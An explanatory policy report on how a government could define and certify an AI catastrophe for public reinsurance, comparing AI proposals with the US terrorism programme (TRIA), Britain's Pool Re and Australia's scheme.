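# Defining and certifying an AI catastrophe for public reinsurance

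## What is a public reinsurance trigger, and why would AI need one?

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to cover part of the claims they pay. In public reinsurance, the seller is a government or a government-backed industry pool, and it covers disasters that private companies cannot or will not cover alone. A public reinsurance trigger is the condition that a disaster must meet before the government pays. Countries run such schemes for earthquakes, floods, terrorism and other perils (the causes of loss that a policy covers). Schernberg (2026), in *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes*, compared 14 of these schemes for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. Schernberg concludes that they work best when the state is the reinsurer of last resort, covering extreme losses while private insurers keep a share they can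 sustain.

No government appears to have set up a public reinsurance scheme for AI catastrophes. The argument for one starts from how insurers stay solvent. They collect premiums from many customers whose losses are mostly unrelated, so only a few claim in any year. Foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other companies build their products, weaken that assumption because thousands of businesses in unrelated trades may run the same one. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three providers. A serious defect at one of them could lead many businesses to claim at once. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, September 2026), Gregory Allen likens this pattern of loss to terrorism, pandemics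 and nuclear accidents, where private insurers have historically wanted a government to cover the top layer of losses. The AI cover now on sale is small by comparison, with Allen putting the ceiling for specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should grow, as one did for cyber risk. Allen answers that if they are right, a public layer would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But that depends on the trigger, since a loosely worded one could oblige the government to pay for losses that private insurers would have carried anyway. People who expect the market to cope therefore have as much reason as anyone to care about the wording.

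### How a loss travels from a company to the state

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler loses $40 million when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, corrupts its order records. The wholesaler's insurance policy has a deductible of $1 million, which the wholesaler pays first, and a limit of $25 million, the most the insurer will pay. The insurer pays $25 million, and the wholesaler bears the other $15 million, made up of the $1 million deductible and the $14 million above the limit. The insurer has bought reinsurance for anything above $10 million on a single claim, so it recovers $15 million from its reinsurer and bears the remaining $10 million itself.

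Each of these payments is made under a separate contract. The wholesaler has no dealings with the reinsurer, which generally owes money only if the insurer does. Reinsurance, public or private, covers only insured losses, so it does not cover the $15 million that the wholesaler bears. Nor does it cover losses that fall under an exclusion, which is policy wording that removes a peril or a type of loss from cover. If the wholesaler's policy had an AI exclusion, as a growing number of American policies may soon have, the insurer would owe nothing and reinsurers would have no insured loss to cover.

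A backstop is a government promise to pay part of insured losses above a set level. The losses insurers must cover before it pays are their retention. Suppose the same fault strikes a thousand wholesalers in the same week, with the same policies and the same losses. The damage comes to $40 billion, of which $25 billion is insured. If the government has promised to pay 80 percent of insured losses above an industry retention of $10 billion, and the event qualifies, the government owes 80 percent of $15 billion, or $12 billion. Insurers and their reinsurers pay the other $13 billion. If the event does not qualify, they pay all $25 billion.

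Existing schemes can also leave large insured losses outside the public layer. Suppose criminals using ransomware, rather than a faulty agent, had locked the order records, and each wholesaler had a cyber policy covering the attack. The insurers would owe the same $25 billion. But the US terrorism programme covers a cyberattack only if the government certifies it as an act of terrorism, and it is unlikely to certify extortion for money, however large the losses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the US Treasury that the cyber incidents most American companies suffer probably cannot count as terrorism (FDD, 2026).

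### The company's own loss and other people's claims

The wholesaler's policy is first-party cover, which pays for harm to the policyholder's own systems, property or operations. Liability cover pays when other people claim against the policyholder, and it usually includes the cost of defending the case. One failure can easily lead to claims under both kinds of cover. If the corrupted orders had also sent the wrong medicines to hospitals, and injured patients had sued, their claims would have fallen under the wholesaler's liability cover.

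The difference matters when designing a trigger, partly because first-party losses become clear sooner than liability losses. An accountant can total most of a first-party loss once the systems are running again. Liability claims may take years, since a court has to decide who was liable or the parties have to settle. A government that totaled a disaster's losses after six months would mostly be counting first-party losses.

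The two kinds of cover can also protect different companies, the developer that builds a model and the deployer that puts it to use. OpenAI's standard business terms, as CSIS quotes them, cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms. Developers often protect customers against intellectual-property claims, but for most other harms the loss stays largely with the deployer. A public layer attached only to developers' liability insurance would therefore miss much of what a defective model cost the businesses using it. A layer that included both kinds of cover could count the same dollar twice when a deployer's insurer pays a claim and then recovers the money from the developer, unless the rules net it off.

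### Five decisions inside one trigger

A promise to reinsure "AI catastrophes" remains vague until someone specifies which peril qualifies, how large the loss must be, who decides, by when, and what right anyone has to challenge the decision.

The peril is the hardest of these to define. In the case of the thousand wholesalers, investigators might trace the corrupted records to an update from the model's developer, a contractor serving all the wholesalers who connected the agent to the wrong database, or an intruder who fed it false instructions. AI is involved in each case. The statute has to specify which of these cases it covers, and how much of the harm AI must account for when there are several causes.

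Size is also hard to establish, because none of the thousand insured claims exceeds $25 million. They reach a threshold in the billions only through aggregation, which means treating many separate losses as one event. The law therefore needs a rule for which losses to combine, such as those that share a defect or fall within a 72-hour window. A scheme may also use two thresholds. The certification floor is the smallest total loss for which an event may qualify. The program trigger is the total industry loss needed before the government pays, and a legislature can set it much higher than the floor.

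Certification is the official decision that an event meets a scheme's legal definition. A legislature can give that decision to a minister, a regulator or a panel of experts, or it can try to avoid the need for judgement by using a parametric or index trigger. A parametric trigger depends on a measured fact about the event, such as the wind speed of a storm, and an index trigger depends on an estimate of losses across a whole industry. Both are quicker than an inquiry, but they carry basis risk, the risk that the trigger pays where there is no matching loss or fails to pay where there is one. AI has no obvious equivalent of wind speed yet. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a comparison of ways to insure AI losses, lists the lack of an AI-specific trigger metric among the obstacles to catastrophe bonds, which pass insurers' extreme losses to investors.

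Timing matters because insurers have to pay their customers while the government is still deciding. Until it decides, insurers in the example cannot know whether they are owed $12 billion or have lost it, and some may stop selling new policies. A deadline limits the uncertainty but forces a decision before investigators have finished.

Allowing challenges to a certification conflicts with the need for speed. Insurers can plan around a final decision even if it is mistaken, while court review may correct the mistake only years later. CSIS offers the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers as a warning. Merck claimed roughly $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack, and the insurers relied on an exclusion for acts of war. An appeals court ruled on the case in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, one day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due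 to hear it. The comparison is limited because the case concerned the wording of private policies, and no official had the job of certifying what NotPetya was. But it shows how long a large loss can stay in doubt when a contract leaves the nature of the event to be argued afterwards.

### Trout's indemnity for developers

The earliest of the main proposals for a state layer is *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), by the independent researcher Cristian Trout. Trout observes that a sufficiently bad disaster would bankrupt both the company responsible and its insurer, so the threat of being sued does too little to make developers careful. Trout proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program, which every developer training a model above a certain level of "effective compute" would have to join. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a government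 agency's estimate of how efficient the algorithms are. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would indemnify them, meeting their liability for harms too large to insure.

Trout acknowledges that this is an indemnity rather than reinsurance. Trout prefers indemnity because it removes the insurers in the middle and lets the government act directly on the companies that create the risk. The choice changes the trigger, because an indemnity responds to a developer's legal liability rather than to losses that insurers have paid. Somebody must therefore first establish that a particular developer's model caused the harm. Trout would make developers strictly and exclusively liable, meaning that they would be liable without proof of fault and nobody else could be sued. Courts would then not have to divide the blame between developer and deployer, but they would still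 have to determine whose model it was.

Trout's proposal is most detailed about how to set the fee. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how much harm various disaster scenarios would do. Experts, including the developers, would then estimate how likely each disaster is within a given time for an AI trained on a given amount of compute. To encourage honest answers, Trout borrows a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30 percent of experts rate a disaster as likely when the group expected only 15 percent to do so, those experts earn a bonus. An expert who believes that enough of the others are honest then does best by answering honestly, provided that nothing else gives them a reason to lie. Developers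 do have such a reason, since a low estimate means a low fee, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

The list of disaster scenarios comes closest to defining the peril, but its purpose is to set fees. Trout does not say that a real disaster must match one of the scenarios before the government pays. The compute threshold determines which developers belong to the programme, not which events it covers. Beyond the general idea of an uninsurable risk, Trout gives no test for a qualifying event and no loss figure at which the indemnity begins. Trout also specifies no certifier, deadline or route of appeal. A companion paper, Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), would require developers to insure against liability for a class of events labelled "CAIO", but the indemnity proposal does not use that label to define what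 the government covers.

Trout has since moved towards insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a narrow mandate requiring a few frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, to buy catastrophe cover from financially strong insurers. The government would remain the insurer of last resort by default.

### Proposals that stack public cover on private

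The other main designs use private money first and public money for larger losses. Their usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government acts as a backstop for both.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage for frontier AI. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb "recurring, non-catastrophic losses", and federal reinsurance would cover "tail-risk events", meaning rare and very costly ones. The version published in the Southern Illinois University Law Journal presents the proposal as a way to limit the financial fallout from AI while producing the information that regulators need. The quoted phrases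 come from the abstract, and they separate the federal tier from the pool by the character of the loss. Under Price-Anderson, the nuclear law, the upper layers open when the money below them runs out. A claims officer could not apply Stetler's division without a dollar figure, a list of events or an official to sort the losses.

Trout and colleagues returned to the question in July 2026 with a much larger group, 37 authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover. Most of the 37 do not necessarily endorse every claim. They propose that the private sector bear the first layers of loss and the government absorb the excess, though they call their discussion preliminary. Their examples of extreme risk include biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems. Their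 glossary defines a "societal-scale" risk, as a rule of thumb, as one above $50 billion, which is almost uninsurable in conventional private markets. They do not propose that figure as a threshold for public money, and they name neither a trigger nor a certifier in their chapter on catastrophes. They want the industry bodies that draft standard policy wording to write model AI definitions and triggers for private contracts.

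Allen's CSIS report comes closest to treating the trigger as a problem in its own right. Allen thinks Congress should prepare a layered federal backstop but introduce it last, after a national database of AI incidents and a map of what insurers now exclude. The statute should set out a category of foundation-model failure, a threshold for aggregated losses, and an authority to certify the event before any disaster. Without these, Allen expects litigation over the trigger to take up the programme's first decade. They match the decisions about peril, size and certifier, but Allen doesn't specify any of them. Allen notes that the Treasury secretary certifies acts of terrorism, but doesn't propose the same official for AI or address how quickly the certifier must act or who may contest the result.

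Even the phrase "foundation-model failure" is ambiguous. If an attacker uses a model to break into a thousand companies, the model may have worked exactly as its developer built it to, and it is hard to call that a failure.

Allen also explains why the nuclear trigger will not work for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one federal regulator, and an accident at one of them is a single local event. AI models are used in millions of business processes, and the companies that run them share no regulator. Allen concludes that an AI version would need a new approach to certification, but is less settled about which existing programme to draw on. In one passage Allen calls for a backstop in the style of the terrorism programme, limited to "certified catastrophic AI-loss events", but in the formal recommendation Allen prefers Price-Anderson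 for its layers. The two can be combined, using nuclear-style layers to set who pays and terrorism-style certification to establish whether the event counts, but Allen does not spell this out.

Neither the CSIS report nor the report by Trout and colleagues contains a worked-out loss threshold for AI. In the CSIS report, Allen credits Trout and colleagues with sketching an AI scheme with roughly $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but their $500 million and $13 billion figures describe nuclear power. They also draw a coverage tower for AI, but note that its proportions are illustrative.

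The proposals also disagree about when to define the trigger. Allen wants loss data first, on the ground that Congress would otherwise be authorising a backstop "in the dark". Trout and colleagues consider the instinct to wait understandable but mistaken. Collecting data first makes sense for setting prices and retentions, but it helps less with the trigger, because an incident database will mostly record small failures, and the event that a backstop exists for may never appear in it beforehand. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A hypothetical event has to be described before it can be priced, so the exercise would also produce draft definitions.

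### Bills and neighbouring ideas in 2026

No bill for a federal AI backstop seems to have reached Congress by early December 2026. The nearest is a Senate bill to extend the terrorism programme for seven years beyond its expiry on 31 December 2027. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) reported it in April. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft on AI that covers audits, incident reports and the limits of state law. Allen's summary mentions no public insurance. China has gone further in supporting insurers. In March, four government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves. Allen's account does not mention any event that would release the money.

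Other proposals would cover some of the same losses without a public reinsurance layer specific to AI. FDD (2025) asked Congress for a federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk, and called again for a separate scheme in its 2026 comment to the Treasury, arguing that the terrorism programme does not suit cyber losses. Depending on its wording, a cyber scheme might pay for an AI-assisted attack without anyone having to decide how much the AI contributed. It would presumably not pay if a model simply gave thousands of companies the same bad answer. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that frontier AI companies jointly own a mutual insurer, which could serve as the industry layer beneath a public backstop or operate without one.

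Another proposal, published by the legal-affairs site Lawfare, would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company could pay. The trigger is that company's inability to pay its debts, which courts already know how to establish. The other companies would still want proof that it was liable for the damage.

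## How does the United States certify an act of terrorism?

The federal terrorism programme, on which Allen would partly model an AI backstop, grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before then, commercial insurance policies in the United States generally did not exclude terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed roughly two-thirds of that, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The office, part of the Treasury, helps to run the programme. After the attacks, insurers and reinsurers began to exclude terrorism. Lenders often consider a borrower's insurance before deciding on a loan, so some observers feared that the loss of cover would harm the wider economy.

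Congress responded with the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (TRIA). One reason it gave was that insurers lacked the information to estimate the likelihood or cost of future attacks. Under the Act, commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy. In return, the government reimburses part of what they pay out after a certified attack and charges them nothing in advance. Congress meant the programme to last three years but has extended it four times. In 2026 the House and the Senate passed differing bills to extend it again (Congressional Research Service, *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*, 2026).

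### The legal definition

Section 102(1) of the Act lists four things that the Treasury secretary must certify. Three of them concern how dangerous the act was, where it did damage, and who committed it and why. The other, that the act is "an act of terrorism", is circular, and seems to let the secretary refuse to certify an act that meets the other three.

The act must be violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure. Someone who disabled a city's water treatment by remotely tampering with its software could therefore meet this test without violence. The Act sets no minimum level of danger and does not define "property", so the secretary would have to decide whether, for example, wiping a company's data endangers property.

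The damage must occur within the United States, which here includes its territories, territorial sea and continental shelf. Damage to American airlines, to ships registered or mainly based in the United States, and to the premises of American diplomatic missions counts wherever it happens. The attackers can be anywhere. A similar limit applies later to the losses the government reimburses. If one attack disabled computers in Ohio and Germany, the damage in Ohio could support certification, but the programme would not pay for the losses in Germany.

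"An individual or individuals" must have committed the act. Congress defines "person" elsewhere in the Act to include companies and public bodies, but did not use that word here. Read literally, the definition requires human attackers, though they may belong to an organisation. Until 2007, they also had to be acting for a foreign person or interest. Congress then removed that condition, which brought domestic terrorism into the programme and meant that the secretary no longer had to establish whom the attackers were acting for.

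The secretary must also establish that the attackers acted as part of an effort to coerce the American civilian population, or to influence the policy or conduct of the US government by coercion. The size of the disaster does not affect this test. Bombing a factory fails it if the bomber only wanted to ruin a business rival, and the ransomware attack on the thousand wholesalers would probably fail it too. The words "as part of" allow for mixed motives, so attackers who demanded both money and a change in government policy might qualify. An attack on American soil meant only to pressure a foreign government appears to fall outside the wording.

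Two bars can still prevent certification of an act that passes all these tests. The first applies to acts committed in the course of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work, because most states require it to cover every cause of injury. The bar is narrow, since Congress last declared war in 1942 and undeclared hostilities do not count. It does not rule out certifying an attack by a foreign state's agents, although the victims' own policies may exclude such an attack.

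The second bar is TRIA's certification floor. The secretary may not certify an act if the resulting losses under property and casualty insurance, which covers damage to property and liability to other people, total $5 million or less. Treasury includes some losses in this total that the programme would not reimburse. In testimony to Congress, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, Congressional Research Service specialist Webel (2025) notes that the floor has not changed since 2002 and would be nearly $9 million if it had kept pace with prices. The House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would raise it to $10 million for acts from 2029 onwards.

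### From the attack to the claim

Certification starts when the Treasury secretary opens a review, and no rule sets how soon after an attack the secretary must do so. Under Treasury's regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), Treasury announces the review in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 30 days of opening it. Treasury publishes an update within another 30 days, and then at least every 60 days until the secretary decides.

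During the review, the secretary can order insurers to report their actual and projected losses, and can ask state regulators, rating agencies and catastrophe-modelling firms for estimates. These figures help the secretary judge whether the losses exceed $5 million. The regulations contain no similar procedure for finding out who the attackers were or what they wanted. The Act requires the secretary to consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would presumably provide that information.

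Before certifying an act of terrorism, the Treasury secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The consultation takes place within 30 days of a finding that the act meets the definition, or as soon as practicable, though the three may talk earlier. The Treasury secretary can certify the act even if both officials object. Under the original law, the Attorney General and the Secretary of State had to concur, so either could have blocked a certification. The Treasury secretary cannot delegate the decision, and no court can review it. The regulations set no deadline for the decision, but Treasury must announce it within five business days of making it and notify insurance supervisors and Congress.

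Insurers meanwhile pay their customers' claims and seek reimbursement afterwards. An insurer notifies Treasury when its losses for the year pass half of its deductible, the amount it must bear before federal money is available. Once it has paid out more than the deductible, it can file an Initial Certification of Loss, which is a claim for federal money and is separate from the secretary's decision about the attack. The insurer should file it within 45 days of the end of the month in which its payments passed the deductible, and usually sends monthly updates after that.

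Before paying, Treasury must be satisfied that the customer accepted terrorism cover before the attack and that the policy covered the loss. The insurer must also have told the customer what the terrorism cover cost and investigated the claim properly. An insurer can seek federal money for claims it has not yet paid if it pays them within five business days of receiving the money. This should help insurers that would otherwise struggle to find the cash after a very large attack.

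### Which policies are eligible

TRIA covers only certain kinds of commercial insurance. The regulations identify them by "line", the category under which an insurer reports a policy to state regulators. The eligible lines include:

- fire and other commercial property insurance
- marine and aircraft insurance
- workers' compensation
- product liability and most other general business liability, including the liability of directors and officers

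Insurers earned $327 billion in premiums from the eligible lines in 2025. The programme excludes household, life and health policies, as well as some commercial lines, including crop insurance, commercial vehicle insurance, burglary and theft, medical malpractice and professional liability.

The Act contains little on cyberterrorism, but Treasury confirmed in 2016 that it covers cyber insurance written in an eligible line. A stand-alone cyber liability policy normally qualifies because it belongs to the line called "other liability". An ordinary property policy that neither mentions nor excludes cyber losses also qualifies.

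In 2005, Congress removed professional liability insurance, which covers claims arising from the duties of an occupation such as accountancy or engineering, from TRIA. Some insurers write cyber cover as professional liability, often called "errors and omissions", and those policies receive no federal support even if the secretary certifies the attack. Two companies with similar cover could therefore suffer the same certified cyberattack, but only one of their insurers could claim. The Federal Insurance Office counted $5.7 billion of eligible cyber premiums in 2025. It found that about 11 percent of the cyber market was outside the eligible lines, but considers that figure too low because some insurers do not have to report.

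Eligibility does not guarantee that a loss counts. Customers can decline terrorism cover, and about a quarter of eligible policies, excluding workers' compensation, have none. Most commercial policies also exclude damage from nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological causes, whether accidental or deliberate. Terrorism cover only has to match the rest of the policy, so insurers can exclude those causes from it too. Webel observes that most buyers of terrorism insurance may have no cover against a chemical attack or a radioactive "dirty bomb", although attacks of this kind seem the most likely to cause very large losses. The government might therefore owe little even if the secretary certified such an attack.

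### What the government pays

Certification alone releases no money. The programme has four payment rules:

- **Program trigger:** insured losses from certified acts must exceed $200 million across the industry in a calendar year.
- **Deductible:** each insurer bears losses equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned in eligible lines in the previous year.
- **Federal share:** the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above its deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent.
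- **Cap:** the government pays nothing towards insured losses above $100 billion in a calendar year.

For an insurer with eligible premiums *P* and insured losses *L*, the federal payment is 0.8 × (*L* − 0.2*P*), or zero if *L* is below the deductible of 0.2*P*. Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion of eligible premiums last year and has $500 million of insured losses from a certified attack. Its deductible is $200 million, which leaves $300 million. The government pays 80 percent of that, or $240 million. The insurer bears the deductible and the remaining $60 million, a total of $260 million, some of which it may recover from private reinsurers. The program trigger is met because this insurer's losses alone exceed $200 million.

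The result depends heavily on the insurer's size and, for small insurers, on what happens to other insurers. The table compares that insurer with three other invented cases.

| | Insurer in the example | Very large insurer | Small insurer, large attack | Small insurer, smaller attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible premiums | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Deductible | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
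| Its insured losses | $500 million | $500 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| Industry's insured losses | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $150 million |
| Government pays | $240 million | $0 | $80 million | $0 |
| Insurer bears | $260 million | $500 million | $40 million | $120 million |

The very large insurer receives nothing because its losses are well below its deductible. The small insurer has the same losses in both of its cases but recovers $80 million in one and nothing in the other, because the industry's losses in the smaller attack do not reach the program trigger. In *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, testimony from the insurance broker Marsh, Sartain (2025) reported that deductibles range from under $1 million to more than $2 billion. Webel calculates that the program trigger is irrelevant to roughly the 60 largest insurers, whose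 deductibles are above $200 million anyway. The trigger does affect many small insurers, and the Federal Insurance Office finds that a significant number of them lack private reinsurance for losses between their deductible and the trigger.

In the example of the thousand wholesalers, the whole industry shared one retention of $10 billion. TRIA instead sets a separate retention, called a deductible, for each insurer, so nobody can know in advance how large a disaster must be before the government starts paying. All the deductibles together came to about $63 billion in 2024, but one attack is very unlikely to hit every insurer. Webel expects payments would begin well below that total.

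The $100 billion cap applies to insurers' losses and the government's share combined. An insurer that has met its deductible owes its customers nothing for losses above the cap. Treasury would decide how to scale down payments, and policyholders would bear the shortfall. Congress has never raised the cap, which would be nearly $180 billion if it had kept pace with prices since 2002.

After most attacks, the government would also have to recover its money. If the insurer in the example were the only one affected, Treasury would have to collect 140 percent of its $240 million payment, or $336 million. It would add a surcharge to eligible commercial policies across the country, including those of customers who had declined terrorism cover. The amount it must collect shrinks as insurers' own losses approach a yearly threshold, which is $58.7 billion for 2026. Above that threshold, the secretary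 may choose whether to recover the money. For a medium-sized attack, the programme therefore works much like a loan that commercial policyholders repay. Taxpayers might bear a lasting cost only after the largest attacks.

### No certification since 2002

No Treasury secretary has certified an act of terrorism under TRIA, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and the programme has never made a payment. The evidence that it works therefore concerns how the promise of payment affects the insurance market, and that evidence is fairly good. Terrorism cover became widely available after 2002, and estimates of the share of customers who now take it range from about 60 to 80 percent. When Congress let the programme lapse for 12 days at the start of 2015, exclusions that insurers had prepared for a lapse took effect, which suggests that insurers rely on the backstop.

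It is harder to tell how much terrorism cover would survive without TRIA. Webel thinks that insurers might well try to exclude terrorism again but that competition could stop some of them. Insurers don't charge separately for about a third of the terrorism cover they sell within broader policies, which suggests they see the risk to some customers as low.

No Treasury secretary has had to rule under TRIA on whether an attacker's aims amounted to coercion, or to choose between certifying early and waiting for investigators. A government that copied TRIA for AI would be adopting a definition that no one has applied to a real disaster.

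In 2026 Treasury's Federal Insurance Office tested the payment rules by asking insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, that also disrupted cloud services there. The estimates totalled about $14.6 billion of insured losses, nearly $13 billion of it from cyber policies. The government would have paid about $4.8 billion. Captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, would have recovered almost half of their losses because their deductibles tend to be small. Other insurers would have recovered about a quarter.

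The exercise assumed certification, as do the office's computer models of cyberattacks. In one model, a ransomware worm spreads through a widely used operating system and causes losses of $49 billion in a year of a severity expected only once in a thousand years. The model assumes that the worm's creators are "cyber terrorists." The American Academy of Actuaries warned Treasury that after a real attack of that kind, the attackers' origin and status could be unclear, and an official statement of who they were might take a long time.

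## How do Pool Re and other public schemes recognise an event?

The British Treasury has 21 days to certify an attack, while the US Treasury secretary has no deadline. Britain's scheme works through Pool Re, a reinsurance company founded in 1993, whose members are insurers that sell terrorism cover on commercial property. Pool Re pays these insurers for damage to property in England, Wales and Scotland, for income that policyholders lose because of the damage, and for some income lost without damage, for example when police close a street. It does not cover bodily injury, so it is much narrower than the American programme, which includes workers' compensation and most business liability.

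Each member bears its own losses up to an annual retention before Pool Re pays. Pool Re's guide for members gives the example of an insurer with a retention of £7.5 million and £14.6 million of claims from one attack, which would recover £7.1 million. There is no industry-wide trigger. Pool Re pays from its own funds and is backed by the Treasury under a retrocession agreement, which is reinsurance for a reinsurer. HM Treasury's *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025) commits the government to cover Pool Re's losses above a retention roughly equal to the reserves Pool Re has built up. The guarantee has no upper limit, whereas the American cover stops at $100 billion. In return, the British government is entitled to half of the premiums that members pay, though it can collect only when Pool Re's reserves exceed £1 billion.

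Pool Re first tells the Treasury that it or one of its members believes an act of terrorism has taken place. The Treasury then has 21 days to issue or refuse a certificate, and if it refuses, a tribunal can decide. Without a certificate or a tribunal ruling, the Treasury owes Pool Re nothing. A certificate also binds the insurers, so a member cannot accept payment from Pool Re and then tell its own customer that the attack was not terrorism.

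### A definition built around an organisation

The Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993 defines an act of terrorism as one by a person acting "on behalf of, or in connection with" an organisation. The organisation must carry out activities directed towards overthrowing or influencing a British or foreign government "by force or violence".

The American test depends on the attackers' aim, while the British test depends on what the organisation behind them does. If a person with no link to any group bombs a government office, the attack could meet the American definition but would probably not meet the British one. If a group attacks a building in London to put pressure on a foreign government, the attack could meet the British definition, but a similar attack in the United States appears to fall outside the American one. The British definition sets no minimum loss and does not require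 the act itself to be violent or dangerous.

Crimes committed for money may also meet one definition but not the other. The ransomware attack on the thousand wholesalers would probably fail the American test, but it might meet the British definition if an armed group had carried it out to raise funds for a campaign against a government. Most of the wholesalers' losses would still fall outside Pool Re's cover, for reasons unrelated to the definition.

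No court has ruled on what the definition means, so insurers rely on the Treasury's account of how it interprets the wording. *Letter from HM Treasury to Pool Reinsurance Limited* (Nurse, 2025) sets out the current principles. Nurse, the Treasury's director general for financial services, published it on 20 August 2025 to replace a 2004 letter. Nurse describes the principles as an update that clarifies the cover without changing it, but does not list the differences from the earlier letter. The principles do not bind the Treasury, and Nurse warns against treating them as a definitive legal interpretation.

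"Organisation" has a wide meaning. The Act includes "any association or combination of persons", and Nurse adds that a loose, decentralised network can qualify. There is no minimum size or lifespan, but an organisation needs a significant element of continuity. People who act together spontaneously are therefore unlikely to count as an organisation, although they may be acting in connection with an existing one.

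That connection is the hardest part to judge. The attacker need not belong to the organisation or have its permission. A sympathiser or an independent cell may be enough, but a lone sympathiser who merely shares the organisation's aims probably does not qualify. Nurse expects "something additional" to link the act to a specific organisation, but does not specify what. If an attacker had read a group's propaganda but never contacted it, the Treasury would have to decide whether reading it was enough.

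The requirement of force or violence is loose. An organisation that only raises money for other people's violence can meet it, as can one that also does peaceful work. Its cause may be political, religious, cultural or anything else. It does not have to succeed, and it can attack private property rather than government buildings.

Whether threats count is less clear. Nurse notes that the Act does not limit "acts" to physical ones or expressly exclude threats. Yet Pool Re tells members that it does not cover bomb hoaxes and threats, because there would be no act of terrorism for the Treasury to certify. A business that closed for a week after a credible threat would need to know which reading the Treasury would follow.

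### Digital attacks that cause physical damage

A certificate establishes that an event was terrorism, but the reinsurance treaty between Pool Re and its members determines which losses count. The treaty excludes losses from damaged computers or corrupted data when the cause is a virus, hacking, phishing or a denial-of-service attack, which disables a system, often by flooding it with traffic. It then restores part of that cover, on three main conditions:

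- The loss must result from a listed physical event, such as a fire, an explosion, a flood, a vehicle impact, or damage to buildings or to machinery other than computers.
- It must consist of the cost of repairing or replacing property, certain income lost because of physical damage, or the cost of cancelling or moving an event.
- The attackers or their organisation must not be part of a government, under its control or acting for it.

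Money, cryptocurrency, financial securities and data do not count as property for this purpose.

Suppose members of a qualifying organisation break into a chemical plant's control system and overheat a tank until it explodes. Pool Re would cover the rebuilding and the plant's lost income, even though corrupted data set off the explosion. If the attackers had instead erased the plant's records and stopped production for a month, Pool Re would cover nothing. The thousand wholesalers would also get nothing, because their loss came from locked data. Pool Re would not pay for the explosion if the attackers were working for a foreign state. A Treasury certificate would not settle whether they were, since it establishes only that an act of terrorism took place.

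The restored cover applies only to members' property insurance and the business interruption cover that goes with it, not to separate cover for income lost without damage. If hackers caused an explosion and police closed the surrounding streets, a shop outside the cordon could not claim under that separate cover for income lost because customers stayed away.

The 2025 treaty mentions AI in two definitions. A virus includes code that an AI system generates or operates to damage computers or data, and phishing includes deception by or against an AI system. Both definitions belong to the exclusion, so the treaty treats malware written by AI like any other malware. Pool Re would not pay for data that such malware destroyed but might pay for a fire it started. The treaty does not extend the definition of terrorism to an AI system acting on its own.

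After certification, Pool Re has 28 days to tell members whether the act was "conventional" or used nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological or cyber means, because each member's retention differs between the two. The treaty's definition of cyber terrorism is wider than the Act's definition of terrorism, since it includes people acting alone who intend only to cause harm. This does not widen the cover, because Pool Re applies the cyber definition only to acts that already count as terrorism under the Act.

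### A minister's declaration in Australia

Australia also relies on a minister, but its scheme works differently after the decision. The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation, a public body, runs the country's terrorism reinsurance pool. On 15 December 2025, the day after a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, the corporation reminded insurers in its *Incident Notification* (2025) that the terrorism provisions of the Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance Act 2003 would have no effect until the minister declared a terrorist incident. It asked insurers to start reporting possible losses in the meantime.

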